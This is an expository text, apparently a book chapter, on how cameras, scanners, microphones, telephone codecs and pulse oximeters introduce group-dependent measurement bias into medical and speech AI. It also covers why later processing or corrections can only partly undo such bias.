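Many newer systems build on a pathology foundation model, a large encoder trained on huge numbers of slide images, mostly without labels. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) explains that such training rewards an encoder for capturing any difference between images, including technical ones. Training on slides from many hospitals therefore may not teach the encoder to ignore which hospital a slide came from.

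de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced a measure called the robustness index. For each small patch of tissue, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and calculated

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same medical centre

adding up the counts over all patches. If a typical patch has 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre, the index is 0.75. The test used 2,000 patches of ordinary tissue from five organs, each with its own cancer type, and five centres. The cancer types and the centres have the same mix of group sizes in this set, so an encoder that arranged the patches at random would score about 1.

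Only one of the ten foundation models, Virchow2, scored above 1:

| Encoder | Robustness index | Cancer type identified | Medical centre identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 78.6% | 95.7% |

The last two columns show how accurately a simple classifier could predict each fact from the embeddings. For Virchow2, both columns use the shorter of its two embeddings. Virchow2's embeddings held almost as much information about the centre as the others did, but that information had less influence on which patches had similar embeddings. Phikon-v2 had the best accuracy for cancer type in this table and the worst index, so a developer who looked only at that accuracy would have chosen the encoder most affected by the centre.

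The errors were also linked to the centre. When a classifier that copies the label of the most similar patches got the cancer type wrong, the researchers checked where the misleading patches came from. If the centre had no effect, a fifth of them would come from the same centre as the test patch. Among the closest neighbours in Phikon-v2, more than 95 per cent did.

Kömen and colleagues then built on this work with a public benchmark, PathoROB, which has about 100,000 patches from 34 centres. Their revised index runs from 0 to 1, so its values aren't comparable with those above. The 20 encoders they tested scored between 0.463 and 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Encoders trained on more data tended to score higher. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, says that the hospital could be identified from the embeddings with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy. In one test,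 a model confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

Aignostics, a company that also took part, uses PathoROB scores to present its encoder as robust, so independent checks are useful. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) tested 20 encoders with a different measure and ranked them similarly on three benchmarks, which suggests that the differences between encoders don't depend on one set of slides.

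Colour normalisation and statistical corrections to the embeddings reduced the errors in PathoROB but did not eliminate them. Further training seems to help more. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the PathoROB index of every encoder tested by 0.048 to 0.366, bringing many close to 0.9. But a measure of how well the embeddings group tissue by type fell slightly on the TCGA slides.

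These scores don't isolate the scanner's effect, because centres also differ in how they take, preserve and slice tissue. Experiments that change only the stain or the scanner have had more favourable results. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) tested seven models on soft tissue tumours this way and found encouraging robustness in UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

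A model that ranks cells correctly on every scanner can still make different decisions from one scanner to the next. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) reports that when laboratories rescan the same slides, the AUC for dividing cells stays largely stable but the model's probabilities shift. As with the oximeter's offset, a fixed threshold then no longer catches the same cases. If the threshold is 0.50 and a new scanner lowers every score by 0.10, the model misses every dividing cell that used to score between 0.50 and 0.60. A hospital that replaces its scanner would therefore need to recheck the threshold, even if the model's published AUC still holds.

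## Microphones, telephone bandwidth and speech codecs

Sound recordings, like photographs, pass through a chain of equipment whose defaults can favour some people over others. The best-known default is the telephone's narrow frequency range. Engineers chose it decades before anyone trained a speech model, and many calls still use it.

### From air pressure to a file

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure, and its frequency is the number of cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz). A microphone turns the pressure into a voltage, but responds more strongly to some frequencies than to others. If it records 6,000 Hz at half the strength of 1,000 Hz, anyone who knows this can double the signal at 6,000 Hz, but that also doubles the microphone's own noise at that frequency.

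Automatic gain control adjusts the volume, as automatic exposure adjusts brightness in a camera. If it turns the volume down for a loud person, the device may record the first words of a quieter person too faintly. Noise suppression removes sounds that the software classifies as background noise. The consonants "s" and "f" are short hisses, so strong suppression can weaken them too.

*The Voice on the Line* (2026) tested a voice isolator, software meant to remove everything except the caller's voice, by running it on calls before they reached the speech recogniser Parakeet. In six noisy calls, Parakeet got 220 of the callers' words right without the isolator. With it, Parakeet got 204 right on a line that carried a wide range of frequencies and 120 on a telephone line. The telephone line lacked high frequencies and had a faint, steady noise above the speech band. This noise alone did no harm,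 but it made the effect of the missing frequencies worse. The calls used to train the isolator had also lacked high frequencies, but they had never contained sound above the speech band.

Noise suppression can also help if software applies it selectively. *DENOASR* (2024) cleaned only the recordings that a program rated as hard to understand. With Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, this reduced the differences in errors between speakers grouped by native region, experience and academic discipline. With another recogniser, it reduced two of the three differences.

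The last steps are sampling, which records the signal's value at regular moments, and compression by a codec. G.711, the standard codec of the telephone network, stores 8,000 samples a second with 8 bits each, or 64 kilobits per second. The codec spaces its 256 levels closely for quiet sounds and widely for loud ones. In the µ-law version, used mainly in North America and Japan, a signal of strength *x* (from 0 to 1) goes to

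level = ln(1 + 255x) / ln(256)

A signal at 1 per cent of full strength is therefore 23 per cent of the way up the scale. Gamma encoding similarly gives more of the scale to the dark parts of a picture. Evenly spaced levels work less well for speech. In *Factors affecting ASR performance*, Basu, K J and colleagues (2026) reduced Hindi recordings to evenly spaced levels. Two speech recognisers still worked adequately at 10 and 12 bits, but errors rose sharply at 8 bits.

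### Why telephone speech stops at 3,400 Hz

At 8,000 samples a second, a tone of 5,000 Hz produces exactly the same numbers as a tone of 3,000 Hz:

cos(2π × 5,000 × n / 8,000) = cos(2π × 3,000 × n / 8,000)

for every sample number *n*. Both sequences begin 1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, −1. Every tone between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz has a double like this below 4,000 Hz, which is half the sampling rate. The equipment therefore has to filter out everything above 4,000 Hz before sampling, or high tones would turn up in the recording as false low ones. No filter cuts off perfectly sharply, so the telephone band ends a little earlier, at about 3,400 Hz.

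The limit on telephone bandwidth is older than digital telephony. By the late 1930s, telephone companies were sending many calls along one cable by shifting each call to its own range of frequencies. They spaced the calls 4,000 Hz apart and left gaps between them, so roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz remained for speech. A wider band would have meant fewer calls per cable. When digital lines arrived in the 1960s, 8,000 samples a second were enough for the existing band.

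Engineers judged a telephone line mainly by intelligibility. One person read out syllables or words, and others wrote down what they heard. The choice of readers matters because a line can pass such a test on average and still serve some voices badly.

In a 2019 essay for The New Yorker, the composer Tina Tallon argued that engineers designed broadcasting and telephone equipment around men's voices and then blamed women for sounding shrill. Tallon cited "Understanding Women", a 1927 article by J. C. Steinberg of Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, so at least some engineers knew early on that the equipment could degrade women's speech. MIT Press Reader's *Bitching Betty Speaks* makes a similar argument and cites a count in which 40.5 per cent of phonetics studies recorded only men and fewer than 5 per cent focused on women. The count covers phonetics in general, so it is only indirect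 evidence about the voices that telephone engineers tested.

The telephone companies' motives are harder to establish than the effect. Narrowing the band let them fit more calls on a cable, which was a good reason to do it regardless of who was speaking. The lower limit of 300 Hz removes more of a man's voice than a woman's. A voiced sound consists of a lowest tone and its multiples. For a typical man, the lowest tone is 120 Hz, so the telephone removes the tones at 120 and 240 Hz. For a typical woman, it is 210 Hz, and the telephone removes only that tone. Listeners can still work out the pitch from the remaining multiples. The upper limit matters more because it affects consonants.

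### What happens to an "s"

To make an "s", a speaker forces air through a narrow gap behind the front teeth. The smaller the space in front of the gap, the higher the strongest frequencies. An "s" is typically strongest at around 4,000 to 6,000 Hz for men and 6,000 to 8,000 Hz for women, and often higher for young children, though individuals vary widely.

The table shows how much of the sound's energy would remain if that energy were distributed across frequencies in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,500 Hz. The centres of the curves are invented, and real consonants are less regular.

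| Speaker (centre of the "s") | Telephone (up to 3,400 Hz) | Wideband telephone (up to 7,000 Hz) | 16,000 samples a second (up to 8,000 Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man (5,000 Hz) | 14% | 91% | 98% |
| Woman (7,000 Hz) | 0.8% | 50% | 75% |
| Child (8,500 Hz) | 0.03% | 16% | 37% |

The telephone removes most of the "s" for everyone, but the man in this example keeps about 17 times as large a share as the woman. Wideband telephony helps the man most in absolute terms and still removes most of the child's "s". Whisper converts all its input to 16,000 samples a second, so much of the child's "s" would be lost even from a perfect studio recording.

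The "f" sound and the "th" in "think" are weaker hisses than "s", spread over a wide range of frequencies. Without the strong high frequencies of "s", it becomes harder to tell "sin" from "fin", "sink" from "think", or the spoken letter S from F. A final "s" may also disappear, turning "cats" into "cat". "Sip" and "ship" should be easier to tell apart, because much of the energy in "sh" lies between about 2,500 and 4,000 Hz. The rest of the sentence usually shows which word the speaker meant, but it is little help with a surname or a booking code.

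Little research has measured how codecs change voiceless fricatives. Christensen, in *Spectral implications of codec compression on voiceless fricatives*, compared recordings of "s", "f", "th" and "sh" before and after compression with three codecs, but all 30 speakers were men.

### Women's voices after compression

Siegert and Niebuhr studied how compression affects charisma, the impression of being a persuasive speaker. According to SDU, the Danish university where Niebuhr works, compression harmed women's voices more than men's and could make women sound less expressive, competent and charismatic. In *Women, be aware that your vocal charisma can dwindle in remote meetings*, Siegert and Niebuhr suggest that codecs may suit male speech better, or that listeners may be less forgiving of poor sound from women.

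Altwlkany, Kuric and Lacic (2025), in *On the Language and Gender Biases in PSTN, VoIP and Neural Audio Codecs*, compressed English sentences from 630 speakers with different codecs. They scored the results with ViSQOL, a program that estimates how good a recording would sound to listeners by comparing it with the original. Every codec scored better on men's voices than on women's. The table gives the gap relative to the spread of the scores (Cohen's d).

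| Codec | Data rate (kilobits per second) | Gap in favour of men (d) |
|---|---|---|
| G.711 µ-law (telephone) | 64 | 1.24 |
| G.729A (telephone) | 8 | 1.06 |
| Opus (internet calls) | 8 | 0.87 |
| Opus | 24 | 0.23 |
| EnCodec (a neural network) | 24 | 0.37 |
| EnCodec | 3 | 0.08 |

If the scores follow bell curves, a gap of 1.24 means that a random recording of a man would score higher than a random recording of a woman about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a gap of 0.23. Listeners' prejudice can't directly explain these results, so the signal must account for at least part of the problem. A codec can have a small gap and still sound bad. EnCodec, for example, scored poorly overall at 3 kilobits per second.

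Altwlkany and colleagues suspect that the rules built into telephone codecs fit male speech better. This seems unlikely for G.711, which compresses each sample separately and contains no model of a voice. It also has the highest bitrate in the table. The missing frequencies above 4,000 Hz are a simpler explanation, since women's consonants have more of their energy there than men's do. Opus can carry a wider band at higher bitrates, which would fit its smaller gap at 24 kilobits per second.

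The G.711 codec is still in heavy use. The communications company Infobip handled about 4.3 billion calls with it in the second half of 2024, more than 99 per cent of the calls the company counted on the public telephone network.

A speech quality score can't replace a test of speech recognition. *Effects of automotive microphone frequency response characteristics and noise conditions on speech* (2025) found that the bandwidth of a car microphone had no significant effect on another standard speech quality score, even when the microphone recorded nothing above 4,000 Hz. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) found similar error rates for men and women in three of four datasets, but this doesn't rule out a disadvantage for women on telephone lines, because the comparison did not vary the bandwidth.

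### Speech recognition on narrow lines

The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

*S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words the speech recognizer replaced, left out and added, and *N* is the number of words spoken.

Older systems were very sensitive to bandwidth. *CIS-BWE* (2025) reports a test in which Mozilla's DeepSpeech had an error rate of 2.1 per cent at 16,000 samples a second, 6.1 per cent at 8,000 and 90 per cent at 4,000, a rate that removes everything above 2,000 Hz.

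Newer systems often do better. Basu and colleagues tested two Hindi recognisers, one of them a version of Whisper. Removing everything above 3,400 Hz left their accuracy close to that on the original recordings, and the Opus codec did little damage. GSM, the codec of second-generation mobile phones, consistently increased errors, although it uses the same 8,000 samples a second. The researchers conclude that limited bandwidth is the most critical factor, but their own results point more towards GSM's compression. (Neural networks that invent the missing high frequencies made recognition worse.)

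OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, which probably included many narrow-band recordings. This could explain why the loss was small. Basu and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require training otherwise identical recognisers with and without narrow-band audio.

Finding the start and end of each word seems to depend more on high frequencies. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) tested aligners, the programs that do this, on the same collection of sentences that Altwlkany and colleagues used to compare men and women. Reducing the audio to telephone bandwidth raised the average error of one aligner, Qwen3-ForcedAligner, from 30 to 53 milliseconds, and that of the best aligner from 19 to 25. The error of a less precise aligner, initially 37.5 milliseconds, barely changed. Adding a telephone codec usually made little further difference, and even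 GSM had almost no effect on Qwen3's error, so a codec that harms one task can barely affect another.

Speech encoders pick up traces of the microphone, much as image encoders pick up traces of the camera. *Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?* (2026) trained classifiers to identify a speaker's region from an encoder's output. With nine regions, guessing would give an accuracy of 0.11. The classifiers' average accuracy was 0.36 when the training and test recordings came from the same microphone and 0.27 when they came from different ones. About a third of the improvement over guessing therefore depended on matching microphones.

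### Recording quality and racial gaps

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. These systems are now old, but the study still influences how researchers explain such gaps.

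A speech recogniser of that period had an acoustic model, which interprets sounds, and a language model, which predicts likely words. Koenecke and colleagues attributed the higher error rate for Black speakers than for white speakers to the acoustic models, and thought the likely cause was too little Black speech in the training data. They found little sign that the language models were at fault. At least 98 per cent of the words from both groups were in the systems' vocabularies, and three publicly available language models predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better than the white speakers'. On 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, the average error rate was still 0.19 for Black speakers and 0.10 for white speakers.

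Martin and Tang (2020) replied that speech recognition must also account for grammar. They studied the habitual "be" of African American English, as in "she be working", which describes something a person does regularly.

Comparing identical phrases rules out differences in wording, but the recordings could still differ. The interviews from Princeville, a small town in North Carolina, were on cassette tape, while those from the other four places were digital. Princeville also had the highest error rate. Koenecke and colleagues mentioned the tapes but thought them unlikely to affect the main results.

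In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) found that Whisper's word error rate was 56 per cent on the taped Princeville interviews, compared with 25 to 27 per cent on digitally recorded interviews with Black speakers in Georgia. They also tested Whisper on 316 utterances from a documentary film in which Black residents of Princeville answered similar questions, recorded with professional equipment. Its error rate on these was 29 per cent.

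This suggests that the recording caused a large part of the errors on Princeville's speech. But the film may have featured different residents, and people may speak more carefully for a film crew. Li and colleagues also trained a small language model on the transcripts from each place. The models trained on the other places predicted Princeville's transcripts worst, so the town's way of speaking differs as well as its recordings.

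Tape can't explain the whole racial gap in the 2020 study, because the interviews from Washington, DC, were digital and still had a median error rate of 0.31, compared with 0.18 and 0.15 at the two places with white speakers. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used the fewest features of African American English, the median was 0.20. This pattern fits pronunciation and training data better than recording equipment. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) tested the role of training data more directly and found that further training on Black speech reduced a recogniser's racial gap but did not eliminate it.

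In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested whether recording quality explained differences in error rates between ethnic groups in Fair-Speech, a collection in which 593 people read commands for a voice assistant. They estimated how loud the speech was compared with the background noise and adjusted the error rates for it. Differences between the groups remained in all 34 combinations of model and numerical precision. The ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest rose by an average of 15 per cent, so noise had made the gap look smaller than it was. The adjustment doesn't cover echo or distortion, and a recording with little background noise can still lack high frequencies.

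Codecs are also an unlikely source of a racial gap, since Altwlkany and colleagues found no meaningful difference in sound quality by race or American dialect region. Damaged audio doesn't always widen gaps between groups. When *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) blanked out parts of recordings, errors rose but the gaps narrowed. Inserting silence, however, made some models invent words more often for some groups than for others.

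Recording conditions can therefore explain much of the error rate in a particular set of recordings, as they probably do in Princeville, but current evidence points to accent and training data as the main causes of the wider racial gap. None of these studies recorded the same speakers through a good microphone and a telephone line at the same time and compared the errors by group, which would give a proper estimate of how much the telephone contributes to the gap.

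### Coughs that gave away the sampling rate

During the covid-19 pandemic, many researchers tried to detect the infection from coughs or speech. *A Summary of the ComParE COVID-19 Challenges* (Coppock, Gerczuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition in which 19 teams submitted predictions for recordings that volunteers sent in through an app or website.

Early in the data collection, the label for a negative test could also have meant "not tested", so the organisers left out all negative recordings from that period but kept the positive ones. The system accepted recordings with low sampling rates only during this period. As a result, every recording in the competition with fewer than 12,000 samples a second came from someone with covid-19. These included 30 cough recordings and 37 speech recordings.

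Software can convert a recording from 8,000 to 16,000 samples per second, but the range above 4,000 Hz stays empty. A classifier can give the right answer just by detecting this gap. Most teams' models labelled all the low-rate recordings as positive. After the organisers removed these recordings from the test set, their own cough model's score fell from 73.8 to 68.6 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Their speech model's score fell only from 72.1 to 70.9. *On the Impact of Voice Anonymization on Speech Diagnostic Applications* (2023) also warns that keeping such recordings inflates results.

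Equipment was only one source of false success in audio-based COVID-19 screening. For *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (2022), Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues collected recordings from 67,842 people in the UK, all with laboratory test results. Their best classifier had an AUC of 0.846, but this fell to 0.619 when they compared infected and uninfected people of the same age and gender with the same symptoms. Most participants had taken a test because they felt ill, so the classifier could do well by recognising symptoms. In a simulated general population, a questionnaire about symptoms and basic personal details reached an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for the audio classifier. The researchers suspected that even the 0.619 was partly due to unrecorded differences, such as the rooms where people recorded themselves.

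## Whether later training can correct a biased measurement

Later training can correct a measurement error if the true value is still recoverable from the file or from something else the developer can measure, but it can't restore a difference that the instrument never recorded. A model can undo a known brightness curve almost exactly, but it can only guess at the "s" that a telephone line filtered out. Correcting offsets that differ between groups, such as the pulse oximeter's, requires facts about each person that hospital records usually lack.

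### What processing can and can't add

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, states the limit exactly. If *s* is the scene, *x* the recording and *z* anything that a program computes from the recording alone, then

I(s; x) ≥ I(s; z)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. In words, no processing of a recording can hold more information about the scene than the recording did.

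In the earlier example of a clipped camera sensor, 30,000 and 40,000 photons both gave a reading of 1,023. If the two counts were equally likely, an unclipped reading would contain one bit of information about which count produced it. The clipped reading contains none, and neither does anything computed from it. The two sides of the inequality are equal for a reversible step, such as a brightness curve without rounding.

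A model can still do better by using a second measurement. A shorter exposure that collects a tenth of the light would give a reading of 152 or 202, which distinguishes 30,000 photons from 40,000 in the original exposure. The model can also guess the most common value. If 90 per cent of the clipped readings in the training data came from 30,000 photons, a model that always answers 30,000 is right 90 per cent of the time, but it is wrong every time the true number is 40,000. If most of those cases come from one kind of surface, the model fails almost every time on that surface despite its high average accuracy.

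Developers often clean up recordings before training a model on them, and this can help even though it adds no information about the scene. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves that processing can't improve a classifier that already makes the best possible use of its input. Real classifiers fall short of that because they learn from a limited number of examples, so processing can still improve them.

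Their model has two classes of data, each a bell-shaped cloud of points in *d* dimensions. The classifier estimates the centre of each cloud from *N* training examples per class and assigns a new point to the nearer centre. Its error rate is approximately

error = Q( √S / √( (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²) + 1 ) )

where *S* measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise, and Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal value exceeds x. The processing step reduces the number of dimensions but keeps the distance between the centres. With *S* = 2.25 and 100 examples per class, reducing 2,000 dimensions to 1,000 lowers the error from 26 to 20 per cent. With 10,000 examples per class, it lowers the error only from 7.1 to 6.9 per cent. With unlimited examples the error is 6.7 per cent either way.

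Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern when they removed noise from small photographs before classifying them. Denoising helped most with a moderate number of training pictures. They had trained the denoiser on 15,000 clean pictures from outside the classifier's training set, so it added information about what pictures usually look like. A rise in accuracy after such a step therefore doesn't show that the step restored what the camera lost.

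### Detail that a model makes up

Bandwidth extension software adds high frequencies to telephone speech and other recordings that lack them. *Fast and Flexible Audio Bandwidth Extension via Vocos* (2026) says the aim is to "recover or hallucinate" the missing frequencies. *AnyBand* (2026) uses the low frequencies as a prompt because they reveal much about the words, the speaker and the rhythm. Its reconstructions were closer to the original spectrum than those of earlier methods.

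However, the clues often fit more than one answer. As *High Frequency Safeguard and Weighted Objective Scoring Bandwidth Extension* (2026) explains, one narrow recording can correspond to many different high bands, so the output can have a plausible spectrum and still sound wrong. For example, a telephone recording might fit both "sin" and "fin". If 70 per cent of such recordings in the training data were "sin", a generator that always supplies the more likely consonant is right 70 per cent of the time but turns every "fin" into a clear "sin".

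Average scores tend to miss such errors because the errors are brief. According to *UDSS-BWE* (2026), the errors that listeners notice often occur in short events such as smeared fricatives, while a training criterion that averages over the whole recording gives them little weight. An "s" lasting a tenth of a second takes up 5 per cent of a two-second sentence, so a program could get the consonant wrong and still reproduce the other 95 per cent perfectly.

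Other speech software has the same weakness. *From Hallucination to Articulation* (2026) describes codecs with very low data rates that rebuild speech with a generative model. When the compressed signal has too little information to identify a speech sound, the codec may produce a clear but different sound. Generative noise removal can also change the words or the character of the voice. *PASE* (2025) notes that most tests for such changes used recordings with little noise, where the software is usually reliable.

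The equivalent for images is super-resolution, which produces a sharp image from a coarse one. *Hallucination Score* (2025) lists incorrect facial features and distorted text among the typical faults of super-resolution, and notes that a blurry result can avoid them. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) gives a theoretical reason: the more realistic a restored image has to look, the more uncertain its details become.

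Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, look for invented detail by having a vision-language model write questions and answers about both the restored picture and the true one, then checking each set of answers against the other picture. This finds missing details as well as added ones, which they say the usual quality measures don't do. But it requires the true picture, so it doesn't work for an old photograph that exists only in the coarse version.

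Filling in missing data with a clean guess can hurt a later model more than leaving the data missing. A speech recogniser given the original telephone recording can treat both "sin" and "fin" as possible and use the rest of the sentence to choose between them. Once a generator has added a clear "s" to the recording, most of the evidence for "fin" is gone. This may be why invented high frequencies made recognition worse in the Hindi tests by Basu and colleagues.

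### Why one offset per race isn't enough

A hospital could try to correct an oximeter that reads too high for one group by subtracting that group's average error. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli, 2022) tests this approach on 218,000 pairs of oximeter readings and blood samples from the eICU database. Readings were on average 2.60 points too high for Black patients and 1.58 points too high for white patients. The errors also varied more for Black patients, with 8.1 per cent of their readings wrong by more than 10 points, compared with 4.9 per cent for white patients.

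Subtracting an average does nothing about scatter. Take two groups with a true saturation of 87 per cent and an alarm that sounds below 92, and assume that someone has already removed both groups' biases completely. If the scatter (standard deviation) is 2 points in one group, a reading has to be 2.5 standard deviations too high to be missed, which happens 0.6 per cent of the time. If it is 3 points in the other, 1.7 standard deviations are enough, and the alarm misses 4.8 per cent of cases. A higher alarm level for the second group would fix this but would cause false alarms in patients whose true saturation is a healthy 97:

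| Scatter | Alarm level | Missed at a true value of 87 | False alarms at a true value of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 92 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 3 points | 92 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 3 points | 94.5 | 0.6% | 20.2% |

Patwari and colleagues found the same trade-off in the real data, defining hypoxemia as an SaO2 below 88 per cent. An alarm for readings below 88.5 caught 30 per cent of cases in white patients and gave false alarms for 2.5 per cent of those without hypoxemia. In Black patients it caught 22 per cent of cases and gave false alarms for 2.8 per cent. Raising the level to 90.5 for Black patients increased detection to 29.4 per cent, almost matching white patients, but also raised false alarms to 4.0 per cent. No pair of alarm levels equalised both detection and false alarms between the two groups. For Asian patients, a shift of one point nearly equalised both with white patients, although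 there were 20 times fewer readings from Asian patients.

The higher level would still have caught about a third more cases in Black patients, and many doctors would accept some extra false alarms for that. So the study rules out equal performance, but not improvement. Its figures also depend on how low the patients' oxygen was. The same oximeter will miss more cases in a group whose cases lie just under 88 per cent than in one whose cases lie far below.

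Using race also raises ethical objections. Patwari and colleagues point out that race-based corrections have a history in US medicine of justifying less care for Black patients. An oximeter correction would do the opposite, since lower readings would prompt more treatment. They also object that some people belong to more than one racial group and that race is not the same as skin colour, and these objections apply whichever way the correction goes.

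Recorded race and skin pigment can differ widely. The American College of Cardiology (2025) summarises a study in which researchers used an instrument to measure the skin pigment of 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco. Medical records listed 21 per cent of the patients as Black, but only 14 per cent had dark pigmentation, so at least a third of the patients listed as Black had medium or light pigmentation. A correction by race would lower their readings for no optical reason, and would do nothing for a darkly pigmented patient listed under another race.

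### Correcting by measured pigment

Measuring pigment could reduce the scatter as well as the bias. Patwari and colleagues suggest two reasons why readings scatter more among Black patients. Melanin weakens the red signal, which makes it noisier, and the category "Black" in the United States covers people with very different amounts of melanin. The second effect can be large. If half of a group has readings that are correct on average and the other half has readings that average 4.5 points too high, each with a scatter of 2 points, the scatter for the whole group is 3 points. Correcting for each person's pigment would bring it back to 2.

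A correction would not remove noise from a weak signal. Benner and colleagues describe another source of scatter in the readings that a correction can't remove. Melanin lies unevenly in the skin, so a slight movement of the sensor changes how much melanin the light passes through.

Chan, Rathod and Franklin (2025), in *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models*, tested a pigment correction in a computer simulation. They modelled light entering six layers of skin and returning to a sensor on the surface, at 43 levels of melanin and 11 levels of oxygen saturation. First they fitted an ordinary conversion curve to the palest skin and applied it to all the others. The largest error was 46.67 per cent. Then they added one term for melanin:

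SpO2 = −0.0462R² + (−0.2795 − 5.4755m²)R + 1.1026

Here *R* is the oximeter's ratio of red to infrared signals, and *m* is the share of the outer skin layer that is melanin, between 0.01 and 0.43. The largest error fell to 3.21 per cent and the average error was 0.77 per cent.

The formula converts an *R* of 0.5 to 95 per cent for the palest skin and to 84 per cent when *m* is 0.2. Because melanin multiplies *R*, the correction grows as oxygen falls. This agrees with the pig experiment by Putcha and colleagues, in which pigment weakened red light's response to changes in oxygen. It is also a reason to doubt any correction that subtracts the same number of points from every reading.

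A gap of 11 points is far larger than the 0.6 to 1.5 points that Martin and colleagues measured between dark and light skin in patients. Chan and colleagues simulated a small probe whose light barely gets below the upper skin, while a fingertip clip shines through the whole finger, so these coefficients are unsuitable for a real device. They also tested the formula on the same simulated values they had fitted it to, and did not test it on patients.

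Chan and colleagues say the correction needs a melanin measurement accurate to within 5 per cent. In the example above, an *m* of 0.21 instead of 0.20 lowers the result by about 1.1 points, as much as the error the correction is meant to remove. A ten-step visual scale is unlikely to be that precise. Chan and colleagues also cite an earlier correction, based on the individual typology angle, that reduced the bias on darker skin but increased errors on other skin tones.

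A correction that rises evenly with skin tone could overcorrect readings for people with medium skin. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) reports occult hypoxemia (here an SaO2 below 90 per cent with a pulse oximeter reading of at least 90 per cent) in 6.6 per cent of OpenOximetry observations on light skin, 6.2 per cent on medium skin and 18.9 per cent on dark skin. Because missed cases were no more common on medium skin than on light skin, a correction halfway between those for light and dark skin would mostly give people with medium skin false alarms.

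Data on skin pigment also can't replace data on race for every purpose, because race can affect health in other ways. Hendrickson, who led the San Francisco study, has called for researchers to collect both, according to ConsultantLive's *Skin pigmentation may impact capability of pulse oximeters*.

### Learning a correction from paired readings

A developer without pigment data can try to learn the correction from patients who had both an oximeter reading and a blood sample. Martins tested three ways of doing this in the thesis that also compared models trained on SpO2 and SaO2. The first subtracted SpO2 from SaO2 in a patient's first pair of readings and added the difference to all later SpO2 readings from that hospital stay. The second trained XGBoost to predict SaO2 from SpO2 and the patient's other data, using only the first pair from each stay. The third did the same with all pairs.

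The first correction made the readings less accurate, probably because it copies the random error of one reading into all the others. Suppose an oximeter has a constant offset *b* for a patient and a random error with standard deviation σ. The root mean square error is √(b² + σ²) before the correction and √(2σ²) after it, so the correction helps only if *b* is larger than σ. With an offset of 1 point and a random error of 3, the correction raises the root mean square error from 3.2 to 4.2 points.

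The third correction produced the most accurate readings and the second came between the other two, but better readings did not reliably lead to better predictions. When Martins used logistic regression and grouped patients by the size of the oximeter's error, all three corrections removed most of the significant differences between the SpO2 and SaO2 models in predicting death. They did not do so for the other two predictions, and they introduced new differences elsewhere. With XGBoost, the corrections had no clear benefit. Grouping patients by race showed more inconsistencies than before, and the standard fairness measures hardly changed. Martins concluded that the corrections did not help overall.

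The data processing inequality may explain this. The second and third corrections calculate a new oxygen value from inputs that the prediction model already has. XGBoost can already combine those inputs in complicated ways, so a precomputed combination adds little. Logistic regression only adds up weighted inputs, which may be why it gained more. A predicted SaO2 also tends towards the typical value for similar patients. If most patients with a reading of 94 really have about 93, the correction will give roughly 93 to the rare patient whose true value is 86.

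A model can be useful if it warns doctors when not to trust a reading, even if it doesn't correct the reading. Sato, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a bedside-available machine learning model to predict discrepancies*, trained XGBoost to predict whether SpO2 was at least 3 points higher than SaO2, so that staff would know when to take a blood sample. The model used age, sex, race, body mass index, vital signs and two facts about treatment. Its AUC was 0.73 on held-out readings from eICU, but 0.56, little better than guessing, on readings from a Boston hospital in the MIMIC-IV database.

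They then adjusted the model using 5,953 pairs from the Boston hospital's earlier years, and its AUC on 3,386 later pairs rose to 0.70. Paired readings from the hospital where a model will work can evidently make a large difference, although almost 6,000 pairs is a sizable collection. The 0.73 may be somewhat too high, since Sato and colleagues divided the eICU data at random and some patients contributed several readings.

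The number of pairs a developer needs depends on whom they come from. If the scatter is 3 points, an average over *n* independent pairs has a standard error of 3/√n. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the overall offset is about 0.1 points. If only 50 of those pairs come from people with dark skin, the standard error of their offset is about 0.4 points, which is a large part of a typical difference between groups. Martin and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting more patients with darker skin than a random sample would contain.

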